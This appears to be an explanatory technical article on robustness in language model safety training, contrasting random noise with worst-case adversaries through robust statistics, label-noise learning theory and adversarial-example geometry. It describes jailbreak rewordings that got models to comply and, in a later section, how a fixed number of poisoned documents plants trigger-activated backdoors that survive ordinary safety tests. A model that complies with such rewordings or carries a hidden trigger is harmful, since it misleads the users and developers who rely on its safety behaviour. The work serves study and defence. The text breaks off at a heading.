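# Natural noise or worst-case adversaries as the target of language model safety training

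## Natural noise, adversarial prompts and two measures of robustness

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. People word the same request in many ways, and the model has to respond correctly to all of them. Some of this variation is accidental, such as a typo, a stray line break, a dialect spelling or a speech-recognition error. Some of it comes from people who look for wording that makes the model fail. A model's robustness is the degree to which it keeps behaving correctly as the prompt varies. Researchers use two measures of robustness, which can disagree sharply. One is how often the model fails across the versions of a prompt, and the other is whether it fails on any version.

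### Safety training and its two errors

In the basic form that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes, developers take a model that already writes fluently and train it further on harmful queries, with refusals as the target answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. Two kinds of error can remain. In harmful compliance, the model helps with a request that it should have declined. In over-refusal, it turns away a harmless one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define a rate for each:

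$$\text{over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

A plain refusal rate would blur the two, and it would rise or fall with the mix of prompts in the test.

Over-refusal is partly a by-product of safety training. Harmful training prompts contain many harmless words, and a model can learn to refuse in response to those words too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which share a verb but call for opposite responses. The paper splits the refusals in a training set into the boilerplate apology and the explanation that follows it. Training on the apology made models rely more on superficial cues, while training on the explanations alone reduced over-refusal and kept safety at a comparable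 level.

Kim and Kumar (2026) observe in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that models that become safer on harmful prompts often also refuse more harmless ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a small reasoning model with two safety-tuned versions of it. Both versions reached a perfect safety score on the most direct harmful requests. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, over-refusal rose from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% in the tuned versions.

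Across different models, though, the two error rates are nearly uncorrelated. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 across 21 open-weight models. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%, and Airavata-7B's were 40.70% and 11.70%. This is consistent with the XSTest result, because more training of one kind can reduce one error and increase the other in a given model. Better training data gives another model a better trade-off between the two.

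Current frontier models can score well on both measures. In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, using single prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the harmless-response rate rose to 99.53%, but the model also refused 0.34% of harmless requests, a slight trade-off. These rates are averages over a fixed list of prompts, so a developer can learn little from them about how the model would respond to someone who rewrites a prompt until it works.

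Correct behaviour can also fall between full compliance and refusal. Refusal training centres on the intent that a prompt implies, which is hard to judge when the answer has both innocent and dangerous uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training on the safety of the output instead, so that the model helps as much as the safety policy allows. A robustness test then has to grade the answers themselves, not just count refusals.

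### Noise, its stand-in and deliberate search

Natural noise is variation that arises without any intent to make the model fail. It is hard to collect in bulk, so experimenters usually substitute random noise, meaning edits that a program draws from a fixed distribution. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) drew 200 altered versions of each of 200 examples per task. Their edits included keyboard typos, markup around the text, invisible or look-alike characters and changes to the prompt's template, none of which change the meaning for a human reader. The tasks were classification rather than refusal, but the same procedure works for safety prompts. Random noise only approximates natural noise, because dialect speakers don't change letters at random and speech-recognition software tends to replace a word with another that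 sounds like it.

An adversarial prompt is one that somebody chose or optimized to make the model break its safety training. The effort this takes varies widely. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the unreliability of safety evaluations, puts the default computation for one automated attack, GCG, at 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt. Another attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the prompt and needs at most 60 tries.

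A prompt's origin may not be clear from its text alone. The same misspelling can come from a tired typist, a random-number generator, or an attacker who tried a thousand misspellings and kept the one that had the desired effect on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that random perturbations can be either natural, like sensor noise, or the brute-force method of an unsophisticated attacker. Repeated attempts therefore make it harder to separate noise from attack.

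Noise affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and it can cause either harmful compliance or over-refusal. A typo may hide the word that would have triggered a refusal, or turn an innocent word into an alarming one. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found models that accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. Deliberate search can also target over-refusal. The optimized prompts in *EVOREFUSE* (2025) sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a cake recipe that could "explode with flavor". Researchers ran that search to build a test, but people with a real motive to search mostly want harmful compliance.

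### Average-case and worst-case risk

Both measures start from a loss, a number that scores how bad a response is. The simplest loss is 0 for correct behaviour and 1 for an error. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the standard formulas for inputs such as images, where a perturbation is a small quantity added to the input. Nobody can add a small quantity to a sentence, so for prompts it is easier to follow *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) and treat each perturbation as a function $g$ that turns a prompt $x$ into an altered prompt $g(x)$. Let $h$ be the model, $y$ the correct behaviour, $\ell$ the loss, $G$ the perturbation set (all the alterations that count as permitted) and $\mu$ a probability distribution over $G$. Then

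$$R_{\text{avg}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\big[\ell(h(g(x)),y)\big]\Big]$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\sup_{g\in G}\ \ell(h(g(x)),y)\Big]$$

Average-case risk is the expected loss when the alteration to each prompt is drawn at random. Worst-case risk instead uses the largest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. Both risks are averaged over prompts, so "worst" refers to the worst version of each prompt, not the worst prompt in the test. With the 0-or-1 loss, worst-case risk is the share of prompts that have at least one failing version. Average-case robustness is the probability of correct behaviour under $\mu$, and worst-case robustness is correct behaviour on everything in $G$.

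Average-case risk uses $\mu$ to weight failures so that common ones count for more than rare ones. Worst-case risk takes the maximum, so a failing version counts in full however rare it is, and the worst-case risk can never be lower than the average-case risk over the same set. Wang and colleagues prove this ordering and add that if someone chooses $\mu$ to make the average as bad as possible, the result equals the worst case, because that person can put all the probability on a single failing version. An attacker is in effect someone who chooses the distribution. Robust statistics draws a similar distinction with its contamination models, which specify how much data is corrupt and who or what chose the corruption. Probabilistic robustness is an intermediate standard that tolerates failure on a small, stated fraction of perturbations.

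Both ingredients are hard to specify for text. With images, researchers commonly let each pixel change by a tiny amount and assume that the picture still shows the same thing. No such rule works for text, because a small edit can change the meaning. Adding one letter to "How do I make a bomb?" can turn it into a question about a bombe, a frozen dessert. A perturbation set that permits any single-letter typo includes this version, and the right response depends on whether the writer made a typo or meant the dessert. The formulas assume that $y$ stays fixed while $x$ changes, which is sometimes false for text.

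Researchers use filters to try to ensure that paraphrases keep the meaning of the original prompt. Anonto and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 seed prompts and kept only those that met three conditions. The paraphrase's sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's. The overlap in characters could not exceed 0.90, which ruled out trivial edits. Finally, a combined score from three moderation tools had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70. The 0.60 threshold is fairly lenient, since the embeddings of a sentence and its negation are often more similar than that. Different thresholds would change the set of perturbations, and the worst-case risk may change as a result.

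The distribution of perturbations is no easier to specify. Wang and colleagues note that the frequencies of real perturbations are rarely known in advance, and that the bell-shaped or uniform distributions in the literature are only illustrations. Researchers expect whoever runs the test to justify a distribution for each application, which is often infeasible. For a chatbot, the tester would need to know how often users make each kind of mistake, and in which kinds of request.

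### One request in 100,000 versions

Suppose a harmful request has 100,000 plausible noisy versions, all equally likely, and the model complies with 20 of them and refuses the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.02%, but its worst-case loss is 1, the same as that of a model that complies with every version.

The two measures respond differently to small changes in the example. If each of the 20 failing versions were ten times as likely as each of the others, the average failure rate would rise to about 0.2%, but the worst-case loss would stay at 1. If training instead repaired 19 of the 20, the average would fall twentyfold, to 0.001%, and the worst-case loss would still be 1. Repairing the last one would barely change the average but would reduce the worst-case loss to 0. Deciding that the last failing version was really a different request and never belonged in the set would have the same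 effect.

Real measurements show a milder form of the same gap. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took harmful prompts that two older OpenAI models had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, and reworded each in 25 ways. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.37% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 with 5.28%. But for 27.7% of the original prompts for GPT-4o, and 31.8% of those for GPT-4.1, the model complied at least partly with one or more rewordings. The failures were concentrated in certain topics. The models failed on 16% and 24% of requests for the text of ransomware notes, but never on requests for malware code. Heverin reworded the prompts deliberately, so they are not a sample of natural noise. Some rewordings asked for a more abstract or explicitly non-operational description, which arguably makes them different requests, so counting partial answers to them as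 failures may overstate the problem.

The usual statistic for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted attempt gets a harmful answer. With accurate grading, it is a lower bound on worst-case risk, because an attacker tries only some of the perturbation set and may stop before finding a prompt that works. The rate also means little without the conditions of the test. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable technical set-ups, success ranged from 71% to 85%; without the system message it was 47%. They also want researchers to distinguish attacks that submit one finished prompt from those that submit many and stop at the first success, because each extra attempt is another chance for an automated grader to mistake a safe answer for a harmful one. Small samples make the rate imprecise.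 With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, Beyer and colleagues argue that developers should always report over-refusal alongside the rate.

The developer of the model in the example has to decide whether training should reduce the 0.02% failure rate that ordinary users encounter by accident, or eliminate every failing version that an attacker could find. Whether reducing one risk also reduces the other depends on what the 20 failing versions have in common. If they share a cause, training on a random sample of noisy prompts might include a few of them and fix them all. If they are unrelated, random training will mostly miss them, and a search that finds and fixes one will leave the other 19.

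## Contamination models and breakdown points in robust statistics

Statisticians had to choose between guarding against accidental errors and guarding against deliberate ones long before language models existed. Some values in a data set are wrong because an instrument malfunctioned or a clerk misplaced a decimal point, and others may have been falsified. Robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s, studies estimates that stay close to the truth in either case. Its contamination models apply directly to safety training data, but much more loosely to the prompts a finished model receives.

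### Who corrupts the data

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed the model that still bears his name. Clean data would come from a distribution $P$, but the analyst receives data from a mixture:

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

In Huber's model, each data point comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$. $Q$ can be any distribution. It could be identical to $P$, which would make the contamination harmless, or it could put all its weight on one absurd value. A guarantee has to hold for the worst $Q$. However, whoever picks $Q$ does so before the analyst draws the sample, and can only add bad points, not delete good ones.

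The strong contamination model has neither limit. In the definition from *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), an adversary inspects $n$ clean points after they are drawn and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points. The analyst sees only the resulting dataset.

An adversary's ability to see the sample is separate from its ability to delete points from it. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious adversary must choose its corruption beforehand. In one oblivious model, the adversary may shift the distribution that the sample is drawn from by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). This amounts to deleting and adding points without seeing any.

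### The breakdown points of the mean and the median

The breakdown point of an estimate, such as an estimate of the centre of a set of measurements, is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines it as the lowest level of corruption that can drive the maximum bias to infinity.

Changing one value in a sample can move the mean by any amount, because adding $nM$ to one of the $n$ values moves the mean by $M$. The mean's breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, which approaches zero as the sample grows.

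The median holds out much longer. Take 101 values, so that the median is the 51st in order, and let an adversary replace 50 of them. If all 50 replacements are enormous, the 51 genuine values fill the first 51 places, and the median is the largest genuine value. If all 50 are hugely negative, the median is the smallest genuine value. Any other arrangement leaves it somewhere between these two. With 51 replacements, however, the adversary owns the majority and can put the median anywhere. The breakdown point is 51/101, and it approaches one half in large samples. (Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, uses a slightly different convention and reports the largest fraction that the estimate survives, here 50/101.)

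No estimate that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half. If half the values cluster around zero and the other half form an identical cluster around a million, either cluster could be the genuine one, and no single number is close to both. A trimmed mean, which discards the share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, has a breakdown point of $\alpha$. Adrover and Ruiz (2025) note in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* that John Tukey's generalization of the median to several dimensions, the most famous one, has an asymptotic breakdown point of only one third.

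### How wrong the median can be before it breaks

The breakdown point is the level of contamination at which an estimate becomes worthless. It does not measure how good the estimate is at lower levels. For that, Adrover and Ruiz prefer the maximum bias, which is the largest error that a given level of contamination can cause in an infinitely large sample.

For a standard normal distribution (centre 0, standard deviation 1) in Huber's model, the calculation takes two lines. The most damaging $Q$ puts all its weight far out on one side, say the right. The median of the mixture is then the point $b$ with half of the total probability to its left, and only clean data lie there. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value,

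$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the fraction in brackets is 0.556 and $b$ is about 0.14, so one bad value in ten can move the median by at most about 0.14 standard deviations. The mean has no such limit. If $Q$ puts its weight at 100, the mean moves to 10.

| Share of bad data | Largest bias of the median, in standard deviations |
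|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% | unlimited |

The bias depends heavily on how $Q$ was chosen. If the bad values scatter symmetrically around the true centre, as they might with a faulty instrument that errs equally in both directions, the median has no bias. Under strong contamination the bias is larger than in the table, because the adversary can also delete good values. If the adversary replaces the lowest 10% of a large sample with huge values, the old 60th percentile becomes the new median, and the bias rises from 0.14 to about 0.25.

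More data cannot eliminate the error that worst-case contamination causes. Two normal distributions whose centres lie 0.28 apart can produce exactly the same mixture when each has its own 10% of suitably chosen contamination. Even with infinitely many values from that mixture, an analyst could not tell which centre was the true one, so any estimate would be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. Loh uses this argument to show that no estimate of its kind has a smaller worst-case error than the median, a result that goes back to Huber.

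Machine learning mostly deals with high-dimensional data, where the median works less well. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that taking the median of each coordinate leaves a small error in every coordinate, and that together these errors are of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. At 10% contamination and 10,000 dimensions, a bias of 0.14 in each coordinate gives a total error of 14. Tukey's median avoids this growth but is intractable to compute in general, and fast methods that also avoid it appeared only in 2016. The problem is hard partly because outliers in high dimensions can shift the mean a lot even when none of them looks unusual by itself.

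### Random and chosen label errors

Deciding whether to answer or decline a request is closer to classification than to estimating the centre of a distribution. Learning theory also has contamination models for classification, and the gap between random errors and errors chosen by an adversary is widest in these models.

Start with random errors. Each training example has a correct label, and chance flips it with probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. A candidate rule whose true error is $e$ will then disagree with the labels it sees at a rate of

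$$(1-e)\,\eta+e\,(1-\eta)=\eta+e\,(1-2\eta)$$

The perfect rule disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, and any worse rule disagrees with more of them as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With 40% of the labels flipped, the perfect rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 41%. Telling the two rules apart takes thousands of examples, compared with dozens if the labels were clean. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that learning is possible without knowing the flip rate in advance, as long as it is known to be below one half. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable, though they gave a fast algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels are random and contain no information.

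Malicious errors are another matter. In the model that Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed, each example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise an adversary who knows the target rule and the state of the learning algorithm supplies anything at all. Suppose two candidate rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share $e$ of the clean data. The adversary spends the whole budget on that kind of input, always with the wrong label. The learner then sees it correctly labelled with probability $(1-\eta)e$ and wrongly labelled with probability $\eta$. The two are equal when

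$$\eta=\frac{e}{1+e}$$

At that rate the labels on the disputed inputs are evenly split, so the learner has no reason to prefer either rule. If it picks the wrong one, its error is $e$. A learner that aims for 5% error can therefore tolerate malicious noise only below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

A malicious adversary does more damage than chance even if it can't invent inputs and can only choose which labels to flip. It can pick a kind of input that makes up $2\eta$ of the data and flip half the labels there, which again leaves an even split. A 5% error target can then be reached only if at most 2.5% of labels are flipped, whereas it can be reached with 49% flipped at random.

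These limits assume that the learner gives one fixed answer for each input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that answering partly at random halves the unavoidable error from malicious noise, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time on the disputed inputs. Earlier researchers knew that no learner could do better, and Blanc's algorithm achieves this error rate with a realistic number of examples. Blanc also traced the old limit to inputs that recur many times in the data. Where no single input is common, a rule with fixed answers can do about as well as a randomized one. The table converts these error rates into the share of corruption that a learner with a 5% error target can tolerate. Learning theorists call strong contamination "nasty noise".

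| Type of corruption | What the adversary chooses | Tolerable share, fixed answers | Tolerable share, randomized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | nothing | anything below 50% | anything below 50% |
| Malicious noise | the content of a random share of the examples | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Chosen label flips | which labels to flip | 2.5% | 5% |
| Nasty noise | which examples to replace, and with what | 2.5% | 3.3% |

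Randomization gains a factor of two at best. Between random and chosen flips there is still a factor of about ten.

### When seeing the sample gives the adversary no advantage

An adversary may choose the corruption with or without seeing the data first. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this difference matters little if the learner can collect enough data.

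Their setting covers most of the models above. A cost function fixes the price of changing any data point $x$ into any other value $y$, with an infinite price for forbidden changes, and the adversary has a budget. The adaptive adversary spends it on the actual sample. The oblivious adversary faces the same prices but spends the budget on the distribution, before anyone draws from it. Now take any algorithm $A$ that uses $n$ data points. Build a new algorithm that collects $m$ points, picks $n$ of them at random and runs $A$ on those. Whatever property of the output one cares about, the adaptive adversary's best chance of producing it with the new algorithm differs by at most $\delta$ from the oblivious adversary's best chance with $A$, provided that

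$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\delta^4}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the largest number of values a single data point can take under the permitted changes, counting its original value. It is 2 for deletions or flips of a yes-or-no label, and the number of possible data points for arbitrary replacement.

The proof works by simulating the adaptive adversary with oblivious ones. Suppose the clean data are tosses of a fair coin and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the tosses, an adaptive adversary can change the rarer side into the more common one, so that the learner receives either all heads or all tails. An oblivious adversary can't do this with a single distribution, because independent draws from it would not come out all heads about half the time and all tails the rest. But it can get the same effect by tossing a coin beforehand and committing to "always heads" or "always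 tails". Blanc and Valiant show that, once the learner subsamples, some random mixture of oblivious strategies always imitates the adaptive one closely. A mixture can't do more damage than the worst strategy in it, so some single oblivious strategy does about as much damage as the adaptive adversary.

With $n=1{,}000$, $d=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives roughly $5\times10^{15}$ data points before any constant factor. This is an upper bound, and the known lower bounds are far lower, but some increase in data is unavoidable. For one standard test of whether a normal distribution has mean zero, the requirement grows from $n$ to about $n^{4/3}$. The theorem also requires $d$ to be finite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a contrived, infinite problem that a learner can solve when an oblivious adversary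 adds bad points, but cannot solve with any amount of data when an adaptive adversary adds them. Data on a computer have finite precision, so this exception is mainly theoretical.

Random noise can do less damage than the oblivious adversary in the theorem, who knows the clean distribution and the algorithm and picks the most damaging corruption that the budget allows. The adversary just can't see the particular sample. Random noise comes from a distribution that nobody chose with the learner in mind. For labels, the theorem equates two adversaries who both choose what to flip, and both hold a learner with fixed answers to the 2.5% limit, whereas random flips at 40% remain harmless in the long run. The adversary hurts the learner by selecting the distribution, much as an attacker on a finished model turns average-case risk into worst-case risk by selecting the prompt. Blanc and Valiant conclude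 that hiding a data set from an adversary gives little more robustness than publishing it.

### Corrupted preference labels

The preference data in safety training consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the answer that an annotator judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to these labels, while direct preference optimization trains the language model on the labeled pairs. A corrupted label marks the wrong answer in a pair as better.

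If the errors are random and their rate $\eta$ is known, a simple change to the loss removes their effect on average. Write $\ell(y)$ for the loss when the label is $y$ and $\ell(-y)$ for the loss when it is reversed, and train on

$$\tilde\ell(y)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y)-\eta\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\eta}$$

The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. Dividing by $1-2\eta$ makes training noisier. At a flip rate of $\eta=0.4$, it multiplies the numerator by five, so the developer needs more data, as Angluin and Laird's learner does.

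The correction fails when somebody chooses which labels to flip. Suppose a set of 100,000 pairs contains 1,000 about one kind of harmful request. An annotator who reverses 500 of those corrupts only 0.5% of all labels, but the labels on that topic no longer carry any information about which answer is better. One who reverses all 1,000 corrupts 1% and trains the model to prefer the harmful answer. Setting $\eta$ to 1% in the corrected loss changes almost nothing, because the true flip rate on this topic is 100%. A worst-case guarantee that overall error is at most $2\eta$, or 2%, wouldn't help much either, because a model that gets this topic entirely wrong and everything else right has an error of 1%.

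Honest annotators can also produce concentrated errors. If their instructions are ambiguous about medical questions, many of them will mislabel the same kind of pair in the same direction. Natural errors in preference data may therefore resemble flips chosen by an adversary more than random ones, and a developer who assumes independent flips may underestimate them.

Attackers can plant backdoors in language models by corrupting preference data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one that planted a backdoor by poisoning the data used to train a reward model and a later benchmark that did the same for several methods, including direct preference optimization. Researchers usually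 reported the poisoned share of the data in these experiments because they assumed that the share determines the outcome.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, with some extra runs on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With three random seeds per configuration, they trained 72 models in total. They then measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's output. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

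The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller model. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

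In Huber's model, contamination of 0.00016% can move the median of a normal distribution by only about two millionths of a standard deviation, because the median combines all the data into one number and the clean values far outnumber the bad ones. The same share can have a much larger effect on a language model, which learns different behaviour for different contexts. Clean text never contains the trigger, so all the documents that do contain it are contaminated, however much other text the developer adds. The adversary in Kearns and Li's argument also concentrates the corrupted examples on one kind of input, and needs fewer of them if that kind is rarer in the clean data. 250 accidental errors scattered over billions of documents would not have the same effect, since they would have no trigger in common.

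The pattern also held for safety training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which a trigger followed the request and the model complied. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The result was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo. Without the trigger, or with a similar-looking phrase, the models still refused, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the backdoor. However, the additional clean examples were all harmless instructions. The number of ordinary refusals in the training data always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show whether a large surplus of refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

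There are other reasons not to treat 250 as a universal constant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one may need more examples. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly wore the effect away. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and earlier evidence is mixed. For contamination models, the important finding is that the required number stayed nearly flat while the data grew twentyfold, which makes a fixed percentage the wrong measure of an attacker's strength.

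### How far the analogy with prompts goes

These results all concern corrupted training data, but an attacker who types a prompt into a finished chatbot corrupts the input. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, separates corruption at training time from corruption at test time. It also distinguishes gross corruption, which completely changes a fraction of the data points, from constrained corruption, which may change every data point but only in a restricted way. Robust statistics is mainly about gross corruption of training data, while adversarial prompts are usually constrained corruption at test time.

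This removes the main resource that robust estimates rely on. The median works because most of the data are clean. An attacker at deployment can alter every prompt they send, which in Huber's notation would be $\varepsilon=1$, beyond any breakdown point. What keeps the problem from being hopeless is the limit on each alteration, and contamination models have no term for that. Perturbation sets do. (The share $\varepsilon$ could describe how many of a chatbot's users are attackers, but that is a fact about the traffic and doesn't limit what any one attacker can write.)

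A model whose refusals hold up until a tenth of a prompt's characters have been edited has a "breakdown point" of 10% only by analogy. In statistics, the breakdown point is the fraction of data points that must be corrupted before the error of an estimate computed from them can become unbounded. A refusal is either right or wrong, so its error is bounded. The characters of a prompt also aren't repeated measurements of one quantity, so the unedited majority need not determine the correct answer. Adding one letter to "bomb" gives "bombe", a dessert, and changes which answer is correct. The share of edited characters is better understood as the size of the perturbation set.

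Even a perfect defence against corrupted training data would not solve the problem of attacks at deployment, because learning theory measures a learner's error as an average over the distribution that the clean training examples came from. Examples that are extremely unlikely to appear in training add almost nothing to this average, so a learner can ignore them, as Kearns and Li note, but an attacker at deployment can send only such examples.

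## How errors under random noise relate to nearby adversarial inputs

An input that random noise almost never produces can still lie very close to an ordinary one. Researchers have studied this in image classifiers, where each input is a list of numbers and the distance between inputs can be measured. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the error rate under random noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. Many real networks roughly follow this rule, so their average-case and worst-case robustness are linked. But under the same rule, a classifier that very rarely errs in noise can still have an error a short distance away, which an adversary could find by searching.

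### The distance to a flat boundary

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Let $x_0$ be a picture that a classifier labels correctly, and let the error set, $E$, be the set of points around $x_0$ that it labels incorrectly. For a linear classifier with two classes, $E$ is a half-space, everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $r$ be the distance from $x_0$ to that boundary, and let $w$ be the direction that leads straight to it.

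Now add Gaussian noise $z$, an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the 3,072 values. Only the part of the noise that points along $w$ brings the picture closer to the boundary. Because Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, that part is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The classifier errs when it exceeds $r$. If $\mu$ now stands for the error rate (earlier it was a distribution over perturbations), then

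$$\mu=P(w\cdot z>r)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 5.54 here. So 99% of random steps of length 5.54 cause no error, but a step 24 times shorter in the right direction would cause one.

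In three dimensions this would not be odd, because typical noise would have a length of 0.17 and would usually stop short of the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, typical noise has a length of 5.54, but it is spread over so many directions that its component along $w$ is only about 0.1, and half the time that component points away from the boundary. An attacker can instead choose a perturbation that lies entirely along $w$ and points toward the boundary.

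### Attackers with partial control

Others had noticed this before Ford and colleagues. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that linear and quadratic classifiers can resist random noise much better than attacks. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. It found that the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the shortest distance, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, another standard dataset, that factor is about 400.

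Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the best perturbation only within a randomly chosen $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space. The shortest perturbation that causes an error is then about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the shortest in the full space. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, so the network loses most of the protection that randomness gave. They checked this prediction on four image networks, with subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. On average, the measured distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

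### A bound for error sets of any shape

The error set of a neural network is not a half-space. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, holds for error sets of any shape. If a noisy copy $x$ of the picture lands in $E$ with probability $\mu$, then for every distance $t$

$$P\big(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E\le t\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

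The right-hand side reaches one half at $t=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So for any error rate $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value, the same expression as before. It reaches this maximum when the errors form a half-space.

The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, but it does not limit that distance for the clean picture $x_0$. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly those points that are more than 5.71 away from $x_0$. With $\sigma=0.1$ in 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy copies go that far. A typical copy is 5.54 from $x_0$ and therefore only 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound of 0.23, but the clean picture is 5.71 from an error. A thin spike of errors could also end right beside the clean picture and add almost nothing to the error rate. To infer the clean picture's distance to an error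 from the error rate, one has to assume that the boundary of the error region is roughly flat, and only measurement can show whether it is.

### How closely real networks follow the rule

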